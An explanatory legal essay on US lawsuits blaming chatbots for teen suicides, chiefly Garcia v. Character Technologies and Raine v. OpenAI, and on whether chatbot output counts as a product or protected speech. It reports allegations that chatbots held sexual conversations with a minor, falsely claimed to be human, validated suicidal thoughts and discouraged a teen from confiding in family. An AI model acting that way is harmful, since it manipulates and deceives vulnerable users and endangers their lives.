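# How AI developers defend chatbot outputs as speech and information, not products

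## The lawsuits, and why it matters whether a chatbot is a product

Since October 2024, families in the United States have been suing AI chatbot companies over deaths and injuries that they blame on conversations with the software. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to reply to what a user types. Most of the families rely on products liability, the law that requires manufacturers and sellers to pay for injuries caused by defective products. The developers reply that a chatbot's output, the text it generates, is speech and information and falls outside that law. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adds that the user broke its terms of use.

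Most of the arguments appear in two cases. A mother brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in federal court in Orlando, Florida, and two parents brought *Raine v. OpenAI* in state court in San Francisco.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. Garcia sued on 23 October 2024 and amended her complaint on 9 November, according to Tech Policy Press's litigation tracker entry, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. She brought the case for herself and her son's estate against Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which she later agreed to drop.

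Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app in which users exchange messages with chatbots called Characters. Some imitate celebrities or people from fiction, and users can create their own by writing a name and description. *Order* (2025), by Judge Anne C. Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's account of the app. The app was free, with a premium version at $9.99 a month, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and over. An ellipsis appeared while a Character was "typing". Characters stammered and wrote "Uhm", and many insisted that they were real people when users asked.

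Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and, Garcia alleged, became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and quit the school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. He spent most of his time on the app with Characters from *Game of Thrones*, and he exchanged messages with one of them shortly before he died.

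Garcia complained about what the Characters wrote, including sexual conversation with a child and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the company had built the app without age verification, a reporting mechanism, or a way for users to block indecent content. Much of the later argument over products depends on separating complaints about what the Characters wrote from complaints about how the app was built. Her legal claims included products liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and a breach of Florida's law on deceptive trade practices.

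Google's alleged involvement began when the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, worked there on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. Garcia alleged that they asked to release it publicly in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud services, including the specialised chips that powered its model, in exchange for a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). On 2 August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to the model. Google rehired both founders and hired several other key employees.

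Google answered that it had been only an investor and a service provider, and had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway let two theories against Google go forward. The first treats Google as a component manufacturer, which is liable if it substantially helped integrate its component into a product and the integration made the product defective. The second is aiding and abetting, which would have required Garcia to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help.

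### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing them, the core allegations are that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, fostered psychological dependence in Adam, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The Raines also alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

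They filed the complaint on 26 August 2025 against several OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whose names they did not yet know. It was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Take an electric heater that falls over at night and sets a curtain alight.

If the owner sues in negligence, the court looks at how the maker behaved. The owner must show that the maker owed its customers a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused the fire and the loss. Skipping a tip-over test that any careful firm would have run might be enough. A maker that ran every sensible test can win even if its heater caused the fire.

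Under strict liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took care. The owner still has to show that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the fire. The owner would probably claim a design defect, which is a flaw in the plan for a product and so is present in every unit. Here, no heater in the range has a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over. California courts have used two tests for design defects since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits.

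Now suppose the heater stays upright but its grille gets hot enough to scorch cloth nearby, and no label mentions it. The owner can sue for failure to warn, claiming that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. The owner must also show that a warning would have prevented the fire, which is hard for someone who never reads labels. In Florida, a plaintiff who did not read the product's warning loses on this point, whether the claim is for strict liability or negligence.

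The defendants in *Garcia* objected that Garcia had not described any habit of reading software warnings or restricting her son's use of technology. Conway knew of no authority that required her to describe one. At that stage, Conway found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the danger.

Plaintiffs usually plead the same facts under more than one legal theory. The Raines claim design defect and failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence, so the negligence claims may survive even if a court rejects the strict liability claims.

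### What a developer gains if its chatbot is not a product

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on social media and California law, gives the traditional rule that strict liability covers tangible products but not services. A developer that persuades a court that its chatbot is not a product therefore defeats the strict liability claims, however dangerous the design. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of teaching slides, says that if the developer loses this argument, a well-developed body of law on design defects, manufacturing defects and warnings applies to the chatbot, and that some would call this law "highly punitive".

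Without strict liability, the family has to prove that the company was careless. They need evidence of what it knew, what it tested and what a reasonable developer would have done instead, in an industry too young to have many established standards of care. A ruling that Character.AI is not a product would also help other companies in the supply chain, such as Google, because they could not then be treated as makers of a product's component parts.

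A developer that persuades a court its chatbot is not a product can still face a negligence claim, because negligence does not require a product. A hospital or a bus company can be negligent without selling anything defective. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, a verdict that SCOCAblog treats as a precedent for thousands of similar suits.

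Developers have separate defenses to negligence claims, including that they owed no duty. Florida law ordinarily imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless the defendant has taken custody and control of that person, as a hospital does with a confined patient. The *Garcia* defendants relied on this rule, and Garcia conceded that they never had physical custody of Sewell. Conway found a duty under a different Florida rule, which requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others, and who can control that risk, to take precautions against it. If Garcia's allegations were true, releasing Character.AI to the public created such a risk.

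The First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, is a much broader defence. It restrains government, but it can also defeat a private lawsuit, because a court that orders a company to pay damages for speech is using government power. The *Garcia* defendants raised it against every claim, including negligence, and raised the product argument only against the products liability claims. If the speech defence had fully succeeded, the product question would hardly have mattered. But Conway declined at that early stage to hold that the output was speech, and she treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

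### Why the two sets of filings read so differently

Character Technologies and Google set out their defences in motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case early because the complaint gives no legal ground for relief. The judge assumes the plaintiff's alleged facts are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Since a defendant gains little at this stage by disputing the facts, Character Technologies argued mostly about law. It said that the First Amendment protected whatever its Characters wrote to Sewell, and that the app was a service rather than a product.

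OpenAI's main filing in *Raine* is an answer, a defendant's formal reply to a complaint, which admits or denies each allegation and lists defences. OpenAI could therefore dispute the facts, and it wrote that a "full reading" of Adam's chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Character Technologies' relative silence about the facts should not be read as an admission. Conway ordered the defendants to file their own answers by 10 June 2025, and an answer was the place for denials. Her order should also be read with caution, because her statement that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk relied on allegations that nobody had yet proved.

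### From the Garcia motions to the present

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | The *Garcia* defendants move to dismiss |
| 28 April 2025 | Judge Conway hears oral argument |
| 21 May 2025 | The court files Conway's order, which lets nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI |
| 25 November 2025 | OpenAI files its answer in *Raine* |
| 7 January 2026 | Conway issues an order following the settlement of *Garcia* |
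| 3 February 2026 | A San Francisco judge groups *Raine* with eleven other suits |

In May 2025, Conway dismissed only one claim for good, intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact. The parties settled before the remaining claims reached a jury. The court-news site Legal Newsline reported that they had released few details of the settlement. The Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the groups behind the suit, described a "comprehensive settlement in principle" covering all the lawsuits families had filed against Character.AI and others over alleged injuries to minors.

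*Garcia* settled before any appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings. A defendant in federal court normally cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss until there is a final judgment, and the case ended without one. Other judges can follow her reasoning, but a trial judge's order does not bind them.

*Raine* is still pending, now grouped with eleven other cases. Seven sets of plaintiffs who had sued OpenAI in November 2025 asked for one judge to hear their cases and *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted it for twelve cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. He also halted all twelve until a coordinating judge took over, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The Raines had sued first, and the halt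 came ten weeks after OpenAI answered their complaint.

Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared pretrial work, such as the exchange of documents and motions on common legal questions. It does not merge the cases or require a single trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, and said appeal courts had so far given little guidance on chatbot harms. The judge's view of whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect every family in the group.

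Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July 2026 that the group of about two dozen suits could soon grow to 50 or more. Four new suits followed on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in their own states' courts, mainly over what they call unfounded claims of safety.

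By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group consisted of 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question in them, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Raine* appears to have neither a trial date nor a settlement.

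## The free speech argument: protected output and users' right to receive it

According to Calvert (2025) in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character Technologies opened its motion to dismiss by arguing that the First Amendment barred every one of Garcia's claims. The company said Garcia was suing over "expressive content". The First Amendment presumptively shields such content from claims for injury unless it falls into one of a few unprotected categories, such as obscenity or incitement (speech meant and likely to provoke immediate unlawful acts). The company said its output fell into none of them.

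Its motion also relied on older lawsuits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons and Dragons, according to Courthouse News. *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, explains that courts threw those suits out because judges thought liability would chill creative work and make publishers pay for what listeners independently chose to do. "The medium makes no difference," wrote Jonathan Blavin, one of the company's lawyers. But the comparison is loose in a way that matters a great deal to Garcia, because Osbourne's song was the same for everyone who played it, while the Characters wrote new text in response to what Sewell told them.

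A second difference is that people wrote the song and the game, but no person composed the messages that Sewell received. Character Technologies replied with a line from Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court decision on corporate political spending. Scalia wrote that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". The law firm Mintz (2025) quotes the company's own version, that the Amendment protects "speech, not just human speakers". But Scalia was defending the rights of corporations, and people decide what a corporation says, so his line doesn't settle how a court should treat sentences that nobody chose.

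The company's better answer was listeners' rights, the audience's First Amendment interest in receiving speech, which is separate from the speaker's right. In its reply brief, the company argued that listeners may receive speech "regardless of its source", as quoted in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025). Garcia had asked for money and a court order changing how Characters behave. The company said that such an order would limit what its millions of users could read, partly by "making characters not appear in any way to be real people", according to filings quoted by AEI, the think tank where Calvert writes. Calvert thought the listener argument critical because it lets a court avoid asking whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking.

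Google and the two founders relied on the First Amendment too.

### Garcia's reply: no speaker, no speech

Garcia answered that the company could not assert its users' rights, and that those rights did not extend to a chatbot anyway. In her March 2025 opposition, described in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), she argued that a listener's right derives from a human speaker, and that none of the people she had sued claimed the words as their own. She called the output "probabilistic computations". A language model predicts which words are likely to follow the preceding words, and Garcia argued that it does so like a parrot, without understanding them.

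Her lawyers also cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which the owners of Blackie, a cat trained to make sounds like human speech, objected to paying for a business licence. The federal appeals court that covers Florida refused to hear a free speech claim on Blackie's behalf because a cat is not a person. Character Technologies called this a "humorous footnote" that did not deal with listeners. It was right about listeners, since the court never considered whether someone who wanted to hear Blackie had a claim.

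The argument about intent is more serious. When the Supreme Court protected flag burning in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), it asked whether the person burning the flag meant to convey a message. Garcia said that a model has no such intention. Student lawyers at a University of Colorado clinic supported her in an amicus brief, a filing by outsiders to the case, on behalf of three youth organisations. According to Grigic's summary in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, they argued that statistical methods generate the text without human intent or expressive purpose, and that free speech law should follow copyright law in denying protection to work that no human created. They also said that a court could not settle such questions until there was evidence about how the system worked. *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), a law paper, also treats models as having no communicative intent,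 and therefore finds no speaker and no speech to protect.

Garcia's opponents can cite a good precedent that a listener's right doesn't depend on the speaker's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. Justice William Brennan noted in a concurrence that the foreign governments sending it might have had no First Amendment rights, but that the law still violated the rights of the people receiving it. However, human beings had written the propaganda, so *Lamont* leaves open whether there is any speech for listeners to receive when there is no speaker.

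Garcia's position was also awkward, because it is hard to say that the chatbot's messages communicated nothing if they meant enough to Sewell to cause harm. In her complaint, she repeated a warning from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, that people read meaning and intention into a model's text. Her account of Sewell's death depends on him reading the messages that way.

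Her fallback arguments did not depend on intent. Even if the output was speech, she said, speech that furthers harmful conduct has no protection, and some of the output was obscene. She also said age checks and filters would not stop the company from expressing anything. At most, she argued, the court should apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows a restriction if it serves an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

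### What Judge Conway decided

Conway took the two disputes separately, and Character Technologies won the first, over whether it could assert its users' rights. A litigant can normally rely on someone else's rights only if it has a close relationship with that person and something hinders that person from protecting those rights. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Conway noted that courts apply this test leniently to sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge, on behalf of young men, an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia wanted to restrict what it could distribute to its users. She did not identify anything that hindered users from protecting their own rights.

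That gave the company the right to make the argument. It still had to show that its users were receiving speech, and Conway was not persuaded. The defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) "are speech." They had compared Characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media. Conway said the decision depended on *how* Character.AI resembled those protected media, and that the defendants had not explained this.

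Conway looked at the Supreme Court's reasoning in two earlier cases. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It reasoned that games communicate ideas through devices familiar from books and films, such as characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a product of its own. Conway concluded from both cases that speech has to be expressive.

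The company had objected that the intent test in the flag-burning case applies only to conduct, and that written words are "pure speech" and don't need to pass it. Conway agreed that the test came from a case about conduct. But because courts use it to decide whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection, she inferred that speech itself must be expressive too.

To decide whether Character.AI's output met that standard, Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which contrasted two ways of moderating a social media site. In one, an algorithm carries out the owners' choice to remove posts that take a particular position. In the other, the owners use an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts, and a language model determines which posts are hateful. Barrett left open whether a human being had made an expressive choice in the second case. Conway thought Character.AI's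 output looked more like the second case "at this stage of the litigation", and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

The judge left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, how much protection it would receive if it was, and whether that protection would defeat any of Garcia's claims. She cited an earlier Florida ruling in which a judge, with no binding precedent to follow, had declined to dismiss a case "in its infancy". The company could have raised the defence again once there was evidence about how the model was built and trained. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, fairly says that the court "punted".

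Conway's use of Barrett drew the sharpest criticism. In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025), Calvert points out that Barrett was writing about a platform's editorial decisions over other people's posts, while Garcia's case concerned newly written text and the rights of its readers. Conway had just ruled that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she then asked whether a human had chosen the message, which is a question about speakers. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Bambauer objects that a work made to give an audience what it wants is still speech, as a superhero film is even if Disney chooses every detail to please paying customers. Bambauer also notes that Conway herself referred to "ideas or expressions within the app" when she discussed the product claims.

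These are good objections to the reasoning, but they weaken the result less, because Conway only had to decide whether the defendants had shown, before either side presented evidence, that the First Amendment barred the whole suit.

### Whose expression is in the output?

Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately, and several groups filed amicus briefs in support. The briefs supplied much of the explanation she had found missing. The defendants had relied only on users' rights. The free speech group FIRE added an argument based on the developer's own expression in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), did the same in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

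EFF and CDT pointed to human choices at each stage of building a chatbot. Staff select the training text and often label it. The developer may write a specification of what the model should and should not say. Paid reviewers then rate sample answers against the developer's criteria, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. Reviewers could, for example, reward answers that criticise abortion and mark down those that explain how to get one. The developer can also give the finished chatbot standing instructions to avoid a topic or press a point. EFF and CDT cited the chatbot on the social network X, which brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions because, they wrote, programmers had told it to emphasise that message.

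FIRE compared this to *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that parade organisers express themselves by choosing who marches, even if they don't write the banners.

Users also contribute to what a chatbot writes. Someone who asks for a poem about trees or a polite email to a noisy neighbour is using the chatbot to express something of their own. EFF and CDT extended this argument to requests that users don't know they are making. Their example is a journalist who was astonished when Microsoft's chatbot talked about its secret desires, although his own prompts had led it there. This reasoning would trouble a family in Garcia's position, because it would make a distressed user a partial author of the chatbot's replies.

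Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that a developer sets rough parameters for a chatbot and then "it's on its own". Scholars who favour protection disagree about whose speech the output is. In a survey of their work, the law professor Peter Salib reports that Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson often attribute it to the creators, while Cass Sunstein attributes it to the users. An essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that listeners' interests are probably the strongest reason for protection. It also finds some developer expression in the output, after considering the objection that the creators of a general-purpose model want it to be able to say almost everything and have no message of their own.

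The developer's claim seems strongest for output such as a scripted refusal, where a person decided what the chatbot should say, and is much weaker for an unplanned sentence in a months-long romantic role play. The claim is also risky for the company. To prove that humans were behind the output, FIRE quoted Garcia's allegation that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every Character. A developer that accepts this description to win the speech argument also concedes a good deal about its control over the harm.

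The briefs also warned about what governments could do if chatbot output had no protection. EFF and CDT imagined a state that bans chatbots from writing wedding vows for same-sex couples. FIRE asked whether officials could make every AI system leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War. FIRE added that courts were already treating AI output as speech without saying so. A federal judge in California had blocked a state law against deceptive AI-made election material. People were also suing over false statements by chatbots, and those lawsuits make sense only if a chatbot's output can be a statement.

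This is a strong argument against a blanket rule that output is never speech, but Conway had not adopted such a rule. It does little to show whether a mother can recover damages for what a chatbot wrote to her 14-year-old son. Salib, by contrast, warns that the consequences for lawmaking could be "dire" if AI output counts as protected speech.

### Covered by the First Amendment, but not immune

Lawyers distinguish whether the First Amendment applies to the output at all, which they call coverage, from whether it defeats a particular claim. The motion to dismiss conflated the two questions. A newspaper article is speech, for example, but its publisher can still have to pay damages for printing a defamatory statement it knew was false.

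EFF and CDT accepted this even though they supported the company's request. They wrote that finding that output can be protected speech would not settle how strictly courts should review limits on chatbots or rule out liability arising from their use. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, similarly told Bloomberg Government that output can count as speech and still be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. She noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

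Volokh told the same reporter that he did not trust juries to make such judgements. He did not think a jury should decide, for example, whether the romantic portrayal of teenage suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* was unreasonable. He worried that authors would have to write with the most vulnerable reader in mind. FIRE supported the same point with a Florida case, *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), in which a federal court refused to hold broadcasters responsible for a boy who was allegedly addicted to television violence and copied it.

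Sewell's age does not settle the free speech question for either side. *Brown* also concerned minors, and the video game companies won. But *Brown* dealt with violence, and it did not overturn *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), which lets states ban selling minors some sexual material that adults may buy. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversation are therefore stronger than a complaint about dark or upsetting themes would be.

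A right that belongs to listeners needs some limit, because almost any rule about a chatbot affects what its users hear. Christian Dobson Santiago proposes one in *The Listener's First Amendment*, written after *Garcia* settled. Courts would ask whether the text that reached the user carried meaning, rather than whether the machine is a speaker. If the text carried meaning, the First Amendment would cover it. The First Amendment would not cover the system's functional design, including a decision to release it without age verification. Plaintiffs could still sue over the content itself, under the tests of truth and fault that courts apply to any publisher.

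In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for libel after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The Georgia court applied ordinary libel law without giving OpenAI any special exemption, and the company won in May 2025 because Walters could not prove the elements of his claim.

Dobson Santiago admits that the limit is fragile. A lawnmower without a blade guard has a defect unrelated to speech. But when a developer builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate and manipulative messages, the defect is what the chatbot says, so a rule against the design comes close to a rule against the speech. Missing age checks are an easy case under this approach, but characters that insist they are human, which Garcia also complained about, are a hard one.

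### The request for an immediate appeal

A federal trial judge can allow an appeal before the case ends if the ruling turns on a controlling and debatable question of law and an early answer might significantly shorten the litigation. Character Technologies sought permission on this basis, according to FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE argued in its brief that the first ruling on a new technology can settle the law for decades. Its example was *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an early appeals court reading of Section 230 that hundreds of later courts followed. Section 230 is the US statute that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of information supplied by someone else. NetChoice, a technology trade association, and the industry group Chamber of Progress said that uncertainty could deter investment in AI.

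Garcia opposed the request. In a filing quoted in Mealey's *Family* (2025), her side argued that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts", but that answering them would do little to advance a negligence and wrongful death case.

In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two reasons. The case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that court could not review her ruling without examining Garcia's factual allegations. The first reason conflicts with Character Technologies' central claim that the First Amendment defeated the entire case.

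## The information argument: words and ideas are not products

Character Technologies also had a defence that did not require a court to decide whether chatbot output is speech. In a passage of its motion that Calvert quotes, the company told Judge Conway that products liability covers neither services such as its app nor "intangible content and ideas". If Character.AI is a service, like a haircut, strict liability does not cover it. Even if it is a product, the company could still argue that the words on the screen are not part of it. The argument about words is older and comes from cases about books.

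### The mushroom guide and the compass

Lawyers usually start with Judge Joseph Sneed's opinion in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In 1988, two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms. They ate ones that its descriptions led them to think were safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book.

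Using Shakespeare's sonnets as his example, Sneed reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. On this view, a reader poisoned by the binding glue could sue under strict liability, but a reader harmed by following the text could not.

Sneed gave two reasons for not treating words and ideas as products. First, the standard legal examples of products, such as tyres, cars and insecticides, are all physical things. Second, a company that must pay for harm even when it took every care may innovate less, and Sneed thought society could accept that for insecticides but not for ideas. He accepted the risk that "words and ideas have wings we cannot clip", because an author who faced liability without fault might never write about how to cut trees or keep bees.

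As a compromise, the mushroom pickers proposed applying strict liability only to instruction books for dangerous activities. Sneed saw no clear limit to that category, since a book on how to exercise is hard to separate from a book on how to live well. He also rejected their negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes unless it takes on that duty. A defendant can therefore cite *Winter* against negligence claims as well as strict liability claims.

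Their best argument was that several courts had already held that aeronautical charts were products. Sneed did not disagree, but he called charts "highly technical tools" and said that the best analogy to one "is a compass", while the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. He also suggested that "computer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might resemble a chart.

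### Book or compass?

Suppose someone describes a mushroom to ChatGPT, asks whether it is safe to eat, and gets a wrong answer. That answer could have come word for word from the encyclopedia, and it would be odd for the same sentences to be a product on a screen but not on paper. Sneed's worry about deterrence also applies, since a developer that had to pay for every harmful mistake would probably stop its chatbot from answering many useful questions about medicine or wild food.

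But the user has also typed in particular facts and received a specific result to act on, which is closer to reading an instrument than a book. Unlike Putnam, which imported a finished text, a chatbot developer builds the system that composes the text and can test and change that system. Sneed's remark about software gives plaintiffs some support, although he made it in passing, about the programs of 1991, and did not say what would count as the intended result.

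Neither comparison fits *Garcia* very well. Sewell was not consulting a Character for technical data, and an app built for engrossing role play arguably did what its makers designed it to do. Garcia's complaint was that the design itself was dangerous. The compass comparison should help more in a suit over bad instructions from a general-purpose assistant.

One of the chart cases, *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), is closer to Garcia's complaint. The chart's figures were correct, but it showed two views of an airport approach that seemed to be drawn to the same scale but were not. The Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the chart was defective because of how it presented accurate information. Garcia similarly argued that Character.AI misled Sewell by making a program seem like a person.

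### The cases that Conway used instead

*Winter* applied California law and did not bind a federal judge in Florida. Conway did not cite it in her discussion of products. She relied on three other cases that reached the same result, each arising from the death of a young person.

In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a Kentucky mother blamed Dungeons and Dragons for her son's suicide, and a federal appeals court declined to extend strict liability "to words or pictures". In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three murdered students sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that the teenage killer had used. The same court distinguished the "tangible containers" of ideas, which can be products, from what the ideas communicate. A Connecticut federal judge took the same approach in *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), after a boy who played *Mortal Kombat* fatally stabbed his friend.

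*Wilson* is the hardest of these cases for Garcia. The victim's mother alleged that Midway designed an interactive game to addict young players, much as Garcia alleged about Character.AI. The judge still held that the harm came from the game's expressive ideas and that the game was not a product.

### What counts as a product, and what counts as a service

Florida's courts have no fixed definition of a product. They follow a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of injury law. That section gives only examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. The later Restatement (Third) defines a product as "tangible personal property" sold for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible personal property.

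Bexis (2023), writing on a blog about drug and medical device litigation, quotes the Restatement (Third) comment that courts are "unanimous in refusing to categorize commercially-provided services as products". Bexis adds that many states limit products to tangible things by statute. The same chatbot might therefore be a product in one state but not in another.

Some facts supported Character Technologies' position, since its model runs on remote computers and the premium version is a monthly subscription. Garcia called the company's approach "all or nothing". She said the app had some features of a service and many of a product, and that Florida law already recognised software applications as products.

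Executives' use of the word "product" does little to settle whether chatbot outputs are products, since banks call their accounts products too. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee court papers that included a sworn statement by the company's co-founder, Noam Shazeer, who wrote of "millions of customers who loved the product".

The Florida Supreme Court has extended strict liability when the reasons behind it apply, first to protect bystanders injured by a defective product and later to cover companies that lease products rather than sell them. Those rulings support Garcia's method more than her conclusion, because each involved an ordinary physical product.

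### Conway's line between the app and its words

Conway found that courts had split over whether social media platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service than a product, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms could be products. The same year, a federal judge in northern California examined social media platforms feature by feature and held that some of the alleged defects were comparable to defects in physical goods.

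The closest Florida case was *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The state trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas in it. Conway also cited *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), about a dating app that did not check ages and showed users the people nearest to them. In that case, a federal magistrate judge recommended allowing product claims over those design choices.

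She adopted the same division, treating Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She did not accept the company's view that a service can never be a product.

Little Florida authority supports this. *Brookes* is one trial judge's ruling, and the *Grindr* parties ended their case before a district judge adopted the recommendation. *Brookes* was also a much easier case than *Garcia*, because a badly timed notification distracts a driver regardless of its content. In *Garcia*, the meaning of the messages was central to the alleged harm.

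### Sorting Garcia's allegations

Conway said that Garcia had complained about both content and design. This distinction separates harm caused by what a chatbot says from harm caused by how the company built the app around it. The table applies the distinction to Garcia's main allegations.

| Allegation | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual conversations with a child | Content | The complaint is about what the Characters wrote |
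| Remarks about suicide | Content | The complaint is about what the Characters wrote |
| No age check | Design | The company could add one without changing any Character's words |
| No reporting tool | Design | A reporting button does not alter the output |
| No filter for indecent content | Mostly design | The filter is a feature, but someone must decide which words are indecent |
| An ellipsis while a Character "types" | Design | The animation is part of the screen, not the generated text |
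| Saying "Uhm" or stammering | Hard to sort | The mannerism consists of generated words |
| Insisting on being a real person | Hard to sort | The mannerism is a false statement |

Conway treated human mannerisms as part of the design because Garcia alleged that the company had programmed the Characters to use them. There is a good case for this, since a developer can train a model to hesitate, or instruct it to stay in character, before anyone uses it. That choice affects millions of conversations, much as the shape of a heater affects every unit sold.

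But Sewell received text. A court could perhaps treat "uhm" as part of the interface, like the ellipsis, because it has little meaning. "I am a real person," however, is a claim, and nobody can explain why it is dangerous without referring to its content. A jury that found this feature defective would in effect be deciding that a Character should not make that claim.

Conway connected the two categories through causation. She reasoned that Sewell's conversations may have harmed him, but that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning goes too far if meant as a general test. The boy in *Watters* could read the Dungeons and Dragons books only because TSR printed and sold them, but that did not turn the ideas in them into products.

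A more useful test would be whether the company could remove the danger and still let its Characters say the same things to other users. An age check would pass this test, but a ban on claiming to be human would not. The test makes cases harder for plaintiffs, though, because they must then prove that the missing feature would have prevented the harm. A check that only enforced the app's rating of 12 and over would have let Sewell in, so Garcia would have needed to show that a safe design would also have kept out older children or given them a restricted version.

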